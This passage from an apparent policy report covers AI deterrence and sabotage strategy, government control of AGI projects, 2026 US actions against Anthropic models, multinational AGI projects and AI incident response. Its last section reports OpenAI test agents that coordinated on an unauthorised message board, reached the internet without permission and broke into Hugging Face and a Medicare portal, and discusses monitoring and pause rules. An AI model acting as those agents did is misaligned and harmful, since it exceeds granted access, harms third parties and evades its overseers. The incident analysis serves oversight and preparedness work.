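2. It makes known what would provoke an attack. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.
3. If a rival goes ahead, the state starts with covert sabotage, for example by spoiling a training run. It can then move up to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.
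4. A rival that expects its project to fail in this way has little reason to start.

The threat is plausible because rivals would fear both the winner's power and a loss of control over AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects them to act with or without a doctrine, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this may be the default. The stand-off is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

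### Can a rival see the red line?

A threat deters only if the rival knows what would trigger it and the threatening state can tell when that has happened. Both conditions are in doubt, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI already helps with AI research, and its share of the work may grow gradually, so that no single step justifies an attack. A model that developers train to write ordinary software also gets better at AI research. Once research is fully automated, further progress may be too fast for anyone to respond.

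Inspections would help, and a state could in theory force a rival to accept them by threatening sabotage. But MIRI calls this circular, because the state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this uncertainty about when to act with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is enough time to act. They also argue that vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how bad it would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the US power grid. But automated research is much harder to detect than a nationwide blackout, because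 it takes place on a company's servers.

MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which spies can observe more easily. States would then lose some of the benefits of better AI, as they would under a treaty.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it down?

Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Damaging the hardware is harder. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Chips of different makes at many sites would be harder to damage than the centrifuges. In two war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

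Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, criticised the plan. One of them goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and says that the basic threat is not credible without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left as a threat, and the stand-off would become very unstable.

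Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the biggest data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that security at most AI companies is poor, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A project that tried to fix all these weaknesses would fall behind. Their answer is convincing for today's largest projects but less so for a government that prepares in secret, since a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more might escape detection.

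Delay may not deter a state that sees a very large prize. As an illustration, suppose it values success at 100, the project costs 5, and the chance of success is 50% if nobody interferes. If sabotage stops a share q of the projects that would otherwise succeed, racing pays when

0.5 × (1 − q) × 100 > 5

so sabotage has to stop at least 90% of them. If other states also punish any attempt with a loss worth 20, stopping 50% is enough. MIRI fears that this would push states towards attacks on targets outside AI, with a much higher risk of war.

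RAND's Iskander Rehman and his colleagues object that a state may as well continue its AGI project when a rival threatens to destroy it, because giving up the project would be about as great a loss as having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even if the state continued. It would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning.

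### Escalation, and the comparison with nuclear weapons

A state might attack too early if its spies misjudge a rival's progress. Poor visibility and sudden advances make this more likely, which is the main concern of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They also think inspections and agreed steps of escalation would make panic less likely.

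A race would probably tempt states to attack even if none of them had a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate. But such a doctrine might also make governments more willing to use sabotage, and nobody can measure before a crisis which effect is stronger.

MAIM relies on the threat of striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say critics should not judge MAIM by nuclear standards. MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged the project. They compare MAIM instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts suggest that sabotage can delay a project, but fifteen years after Stuxnet, Israel and the United States still thought they had to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would also carry a risk of nuclear war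 that the attacks on Iran did not.

### What members could offer

States would have more reason to join if membership brought benefits. MIRI suggests giving new members access to the coalition's data centres for useful, permitted work. Richer members would help poorer ones with technology and the costs of monitoring, and the first members would do much of the expensive early work. The draft treaty allows existing models to keep running, so members could also guarantee each other access to models that the inspectors consider safe, such as for use in medicine or education.

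This may be enough for most countries. They have no realistic chance of building superintelligence first, so they give up little by promising not to try, and many depend on trade with the United States or China. The H200's history shows why they would still want protection against a supplier that changes its mind. Putting data centres on a new member's territory would make the guarantee more reliable, but the member would still have the chips if it broke the treaty.

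Security assurances are promises about how members will treat each other. Scher and colleagues list security among the benefits of joining but do not specify what the coalition would promise, though their ban on using protective actions for conquest or regime change is one such assurance. It would address the fear that led Iraq to obstruct inspectors.

### A state that expects to win

These offers are worth much less to a government that expects to build superintelligence first and keep control of it. Suppose the state in the example above forfeits benefits worth 10 if it races. Sabotage then has to stop 70% of otherwise successful projects instead of 90%, or 30% if the state also faces a punishment worth 20. But if the state values the prize at 1,000, the benefits lower the share that sabotage has to stop only from 99% to 97%.

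A change in how the state sees the danger could have a larger effect. If it values success at 100 and losing control at −1,000, and sees a one in ten chance of losing control, winning the race is worth −10 on average. It would then race only out of fear of a rival, as in a stag hunt, and the most valuable thing other countries could offer is proof that they have stopped too.

Threats may not deter a state that believes it can build superintelligence before others stop it. MIRI warns that such a state might rush to do so. Other countries with enough chips might then leave the agreement and join the race, because they could not be sure that sabotage would stop the first state.

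Denying a state hardware works whatever its leaders believe, but only if the state does not already have enough. The United States has the best grounds for expecting to win a race to AGI, because its companies design most of the world's AI chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and China could each withhold something American companies need to make new chips, but those companies would keep the millions of chips they already own.

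## Should states take control of AGI development themselves?

American companies decide what to train on their chips. A president who signed a treaty on AGI would need a way to make the companies comply, and one who expected to win a race to AGI might want to direct their work. A government can take control in several ways, which differ in who makes the decisions, who holds the model and who can stop the work.

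### From licences to public ownership

| Form of control | Who decides what to build | Who holds the model | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The company, within the regulator's conditions | The company | The regulator, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Government testing before release | The company | The company, with temporary access for testers | The company, unless a law lets the government block the release |
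| Emergency powers | The company, until the government issues an order | Usually the company | The government, until a court overturns the order |
| Public-private project | Both partners, under a contract | Whichever partner the contract names | The government, by ending its support, or the company, by leaving |
| Nationalisation | The government | The government | The government, or a legislature or court that can overrule it |
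| Multinational project | Member states, by vote | A joint organisation on some country's territory | The members by vote, or the host country by force |

Requiring a licence before training lets the regulator prevent a dangerous model from being built. If a company needs a licence only before release, it can still train the model and use it internally, and the model can still be stolen.

Emergency powers let a state act quickly, but their legal basis may be weak. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A state can also own part of a company without controlling it. The US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 but took no seat on its board.

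### What a government would gain

One argument for state control is that governments protect model weights from theft better than companies do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, compares a single project with several American and allied ones. A single project could use the government's best security, and thieves would have fewer systems to attack.

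If four companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 34%, but it might not be, because it would be a more valuable target and foreign spies would try harder and sooner to steal from it. A very large project would also have more employees and buildings to protect. Forethought therefore finds it unclear whether a single project would reduce the overall risk of theft, and points out that the government could instead require or provide strong security at several companies.

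A better argument for state power is that governments have the authority to stop development. A company that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to its competitors, whereas a government can stop all the companies on its territory at once. Some companies accept this authority in principle. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

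A government also needs authority over its own AI companies to make credible promises abroad. China would have little reason to accept a limit on training if the American president could not enforce it on American companies. A law requiring licences for large training runs would give the president that power without a takeover, but ownership would let the government know more about what happens inside a project. Ansari notes that the rules in the European Union, Britain and, until 2025, the United States all relied on companies' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check.

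### Would a national project slow the race?

If the United States merged its AGI projects, they would no longer race each other. Forethought expects this gain to be modest, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

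Pooling chips could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China in the race to AGI. A longer lead would leave more time for caution later, but China might pool its chips too. Suppose the United States is 12 months from AGI and China is 18. If pooling makes American development 1.5 times as fast, the United States needs 8 months and its lead grows from 6 months to 10. If China speeds up by the same factor, it needs 12 months and the lead shrinks to 4.

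Bureaucracy and a smaller variety of approaches could also slow the American project. China might try to slow it further, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created a project to beat China would find it hard to pause at the most dangerous moment, even if the United States had a comfortable lead.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project faces a security dilemma. If foreign spies can steal its results, rivals keep pace and the project achieves little, but if the results are secure, rivals who fear a decisive defeat may attack it. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. Cutting computers off from outside networks and watching employees closely would be expensive and might put off the best researchers. These measures would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack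 could do more damage.

They consider three ways in which a national project might avoid provoking an attack, and reject each of them:

- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might conceal how far it had got. But a project of this size would show in its use of energy, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers.
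- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to leave the American project alone. But the race would then be so close that neither side could spare much effort for safety.

The argument applies to a project that openly aims at superintelligence and military dominance. A government that took over AI companies to slow them down would give rivals less to fear, if it could prove that this was its purpose.

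### Who would control the controllers?

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western AGI project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought stresses that this is very uncertain, but also argues that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

A state project without competitors would have less reason to sell its best systems, so people outside it would have weaker AI than those inside and be less able to resist them. The project would probably also work closely with the president. There would be fewer outside experts who could expose wrongdoing, which matters most for "secret loyalties", where a model covertly serves a particular person or group. Someone who controlled such a model might be able to seize power without the support of soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order.

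Katzke and Futerman argue that the race that led to a national project would make this worse. The government would build superintelligence quickly and in secret, so voters and most legislators would have no say in its design. If the purpose was to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism, winning the race might destroy that democracy.

Lawmakers could write safeguards into the project. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, forbidding the project to advertise or lobby, and requiring it to publish what its systems can do. But a powerful project could later drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, whatever the government's policy is.

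Leaving AGI to companies could also concentrate power, because the head of the first company to build superintelligence would have the same advantage without having been elected. This makes the choice between a public project and private development much closer. A public project with strong safeguards may well be less dangerous if only one company is likely to reach AGI, but if four or five companies stay close to each other in capability, merging them removes a protection against concentrated power that would be hard to replace.

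In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Because Anthropic was independent, the government could punish it but could not simply order it to allow these uses. In a nationalised project, a refusal would have to come from individual employees, who are easier to replace than a company.

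### The American project that had not arrived

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and expected companies to work under government direction, perhaps as defence contractors do. He wrote that states that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

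By December 2026 the US government was far more involved in AI than when Aschenbrenner wrote, but it had no AGI project of the kind he forecast. The closest was the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency. It works with companies to build AI tools for scientific research, but does not take over their frontier models. Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, so his forecast could still come true. He was right that national security officials would take a growing interest in AI, but so far they have focused mostly on who may use finished models.

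### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as a return to earlier policy, because he had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 17 months earlier. Companies would give the government about a month of early access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days.

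Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used compulsion. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, even one employed by Anthropic in the United States, could use its two most powerful models. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, for a restricted group of users. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it cut off everyone.

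The two sides disagreed about the danger. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow trick that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It had received only spoken evidence from the government. It argued that new releases would nearly stop if officials applied the same standard to every company.

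Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Its legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on rules against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

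On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos again. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, Bove reports. On the same day another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group first. On 30 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing.

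The Commerce Department showed that it could take a model used by hundreds of millions of people out of service in an evening. It did not take the weights or order Anthropic to stop training. Its ban on foreign employees using the model came closest to controlling development, since a company will find it harder to build its next model if some of its researchers can't use its best one. The voluntary arrangements that followed may last longer than the letter, because companies that saw what happened in June have good reason to accept a government request even when no law requires it.

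### An accord and a task force

In late September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules.

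The companies agreed on deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will keep them from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. The companies hire the auditors themselves, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

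After the accord, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", named with his own term for AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

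The Force's task is coordination, although its name suggests a national project. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role of the federal government, so its report is due around February 2027. It is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The Force has told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which gives it information about their models but no authority over what they train.

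The Justice Department announced a separate task force on 5 November. Its duties include coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI, setting enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors could punish a company for exceeding limits on AGI development only if Congress first passed a law setting those limits.

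### Europe and China

The European Union has the most explicit legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

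These duties begin before release, so they influence development. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission to train a model, and the Commission has little power over a foreign company that keeps its model out of Europe. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which would exempt more ordinary models from the extra duties but might also exempt efficient, dangerous ones.

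Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering people in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules exempt organisations that develop such systems without offering them to the public, so a laboratory could train an AGI for its own use without breaking them. The authorities also influence Chinese companies informally, as they did when they resisted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, but outsiders cannot easily tell how far this influence extends to research.

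| Measure | What it covers | Binding? | Control of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American review before release | Early access for government testers | No | No |
| Commerce Department's June letter | Who could use two models, including staff | Yes, for 18 days | Indirectly, through foreign employees |
| White House accord | Companies' own controls and audits | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordination and advice | No power over training | No |
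| EU AI Act | Risk management and sale in the EU | Yes | Partly, but no licence to train |
| China's 2023 rules | Services for the public | Yes | No, unless the developer wants to offer the model |

None of these governments had taken over a frontier project or required permission for a training run. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release only if their developers agree.

### One project for many countries

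A multinational project could spare countries the choice between racing to build AGI and trusting a rival with it. Governments would have to agree on who votes, who may use the results and where the computers are located. Forethought published *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) on these questions, though it describes most of the work as unfinished and has no plans to continue it. One note in the series, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English.

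CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is a popular model for a joint AGI project because rivals and former enemies have worked there since 1954. Each member state has one vote in its council, although richer members pay more. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. These rules suit particle physics and could suit AI safety research, but they would cause problems for AGI. The United States would supply most of the chips but have the same vote as Portugal, and publishing the model weights would make them available to everyone. Companies would also remain free to compete with the laboratory to build AGI. France and Switzerland, which host CERN, have never had much to gain by seizing its particle colliders, but a country that hosted an AGI would have much to gain by seizing it.

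Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis went further in 2023 by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, under very strict security, and its members would share the benefits. MAGIC would end the race if it worked, but states would still need the same limits, inspections and searches for hidden chips as under a hardware treaty. The proposal does not address whether a worldwide ban on all other advanced AI development is politically feasible.

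Voting in such a laboratory would be harder than at CERN, because its members would decide when to train a more powerful system and what to use it for. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could block a dangerous step, but also a safety measure it disliked. With majority voting, a coalition could overrule a nuclear power on how AGI is developed and used. Countries outside the laboratory would have a strong reason to cheat, because they would have no AGI unless the members shared it.

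Intelsat is a more commercial precedent. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites, and Forethought uses it as a model for treating AGI as infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested. Comsat, the American member, began with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of some other members. From 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Countries could buy capacity without owning a satellite, much as customers can use an AI model without holding its weights.

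The United States might accept a project on these terms because the country would start with the most votes and could share the costs. Its partners would get access and some influence, which is more than a purely American project would offer them. China might not join, just as the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. If China started a rival AGI project, the two sides would be back in a race, a danger that rival satellite networks did not pose.

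Any of these laboratories could become very powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. This would require a large "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research so much that nobody else can catch up. The laboratory's voting rules would then matter as much as a constitution, even though its founders would have written them without knowing they would serve that purpose.

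The host country would have an advantage under any voting rules, since its police could enter the data centre. Members could spread the data centres over several countries, as American planners proposed for atomic plants in 1946. They could also encrypt the stored weights and divide the key, so that, say, three of five governments had to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. But ordinary chips decrypt a model to run it, and a host with physical access to the machines might copy it then. Special hardware could make copying harder, though no one has shown that it would stop a major power.

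A supplier can have similar leverage without being the host. In the 1970s the United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German satellite, only if its owners did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket. American companies now design most of the chips a joint AGI project would need, and many of its data centres would probably be in the United States. The project's other members would want protection against a letter like the one that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

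## How fast can an AI emergency be noticed and stopped?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two models out of service in an evening, but it already knew which models it wanted to stop and whom to write to. When an AI system does something nobody planned, it can take weeks to find this out. Detailed timelines exist for two incidents that summer. Both began when OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, for instance by writing and running programs.

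### Where the time goes

| Step | It ends when | What lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices that something is wrong | Nobody watches internal tests, or real alarms get lost among false ones |
| Attribution | Someone knows which system did it and who runs it | The victim and the developer each hold half the evidence |
| Notification | The people who have to act know about it | The developer wants to check everything first, fears blame or writes to the wrong address |
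| Decision | Someone with authority chooses a response | Nobody is sure who may decide, or the event fits no familiar category |
| Action | The system has stopped | Copies are running in places nobody has listed |

The steps don't always come in this order. A company under attack can disconnect its servers before it knows who is attacking. This protects the company, but the attacker keeps running and can attack someone else.

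### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They expected to find material there that would help them with the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

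Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems by an autonomous AI agent. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained the attack and had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know which model was behind them.

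OpenAI had the other half of the evidence. According to its technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's systems that seemed unrelated to the break-in. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. Identifying the source of the break-in took about nine days from its start, but less than a day once the companies compared evidence.

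OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier:

- On 26 May, 46 days before the break-in, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, 14 days before it, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, six days before it, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal server. They shut the server down and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again.

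Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. Acting on them seems to have been harder. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' messages to each other meant, and such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

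Shutting everything down also took a long time. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job that used the family of models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had identified only after the others. OpenAI owned the models, controlled the work and wanted to stop it, but still needed nine days to shut down the last version. An outside regulator would probably need longer.

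Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. Two employees of METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices to check how the agents had behaved. They say in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder reports that for a full investigation, METR wants outsiders to run the models, read complete records and interview staff. METR also suggests narrower first investigations, so that others get the basic facts sooner.

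### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages:

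| Event | Australian eastern time | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 29 days |
| Staff read the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September, 6 p.m. | 4 days |
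| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 19 September | 4 days |

The email came just under 83 days after the break-in. Counting from 18 June, the date given by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it 84 days, but that was the date in the United States, and it was already 19 June in Australia.

The portal went offline about 88.5 days after the agent got in. Roughly 94% of that time passed before the government received the email, so an immediate response by Services Australia would have shortened the total by less than six days.

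OpenAI discovered the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of earlier test and training runs. It said it spent the next four weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agent had left nothing running in the portal as far as anyone could tell, so the delay did little damage, but an agent that was still inside could have continued for those four weeks.

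Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Staff then treated the matter as an ordinary software flaw with a "low" impact. That rating fairly described the harm to patients, but it didn't reflect that an AI system had broken in without anyone asking it to. On 19 September a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's head of information security said it had not, because it had concentrated on verifying and repairing the flaw. Both OpenAI and the agency had people on duty who could have responded faster, but they treated an unusual event as a familiar one.

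### Would a reporting deadline have helped?

California's Senate Bill 53 has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines in days. The last column assumes that each rule had applied to the Medicare case and that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August.

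| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 27 August |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (2 to 15 days for other incidents) | 17 August |

Even under New York's deadline, 57 days would have passed between the break-in and the report, because all three deadlines run only from when the developer learns of the incident. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, so a deadline would have changed little. Such a deadline may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents. To speed up detection, a law would also have to require developers to monitor their internal tests.

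The Medicare incident would probably not have counted anyway. California's definition covers deaths and injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over one, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer to escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law largely follows California's. Lawyers could argue that the Hugging Face attack involved this kind of deception, but nobody was hurt in either incident. The EU defines a serious incident as one that causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An intrusion into a statistics portal is unlikely to qualify.

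A duty to report only serious harm leaves out the incidents that give early warning. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason, and Australia is considering the same for AI. In November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. One is to look for ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers who disclose them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

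Australia also plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government is considering a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. This could make developers more careful, but a company that fears prosecution will have its lawyers check an email about an incident before sending it, which may take weeks. None of this is law yet. The accepted recommendations set no reporting duty or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

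A report to California, New York or Brussels would not have told Canberra anything either, unless those authorities passed it on.

### What a rapid-response team would need

A national team for AI emergencies could be small, perhaps a few dozen people inside an existing cyber agency or AI safety institute. Most of what it would need corresponds to a delay in one of the two cases:

| What the team needs | Why |
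|---|---|
| A duty officer with one published address, day and night | OpenAI's email waited 35½ hours in an inbox |
| Technical staff who understand AI agents | Services Australia took four days to confirm the flaw |
| Quick access to developers' and victims' logs | Neither company alone could tell who had attacked Hugging Face |
| Authority to order a pause | OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June |
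| A prepared list of whom to tell | The AI Safety Institute heard after nine days |
| Regular exercises | People on duty did not recognise what they were seeing |

Getting access to the logs would be hard because developers' records contain trade secrets and customers' data, and a victim may not want to admit how an attacker got in. Instead of collecting everything in advance, the team could require both sides to keep their logs for some months and hand over the relevant part after an alarm. In July this would have been enough to match the credentials in OpenAI's files to the ones Hugging Face had replaced. OpenAI's review in August reached back to June, so it would have needed at least two months of records.

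Developers will usually be the first to respond, because the computers are theirs. After the attack, OpenAI expanded a system that checks its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If the alarm is severe, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

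An important change is that tests are now paused when there is doubt about their safety. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, somebody would have had to show that it was safe to continue. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI tested the claim with hindsight, and its staff had already received several alarms in time to act.

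### Plans, exercises and warning levels

Researchers were writing about such emergencies before 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI threat, including a loss of control. It borrowed methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare for events whose nature and timing they can't predict. In a RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend, among other things, that governments and developers build a stronger safety culture and design systems to be secure from the start. Safety culture directly affects what an employee does about an odd alarm on a Saturday such as 27 June.

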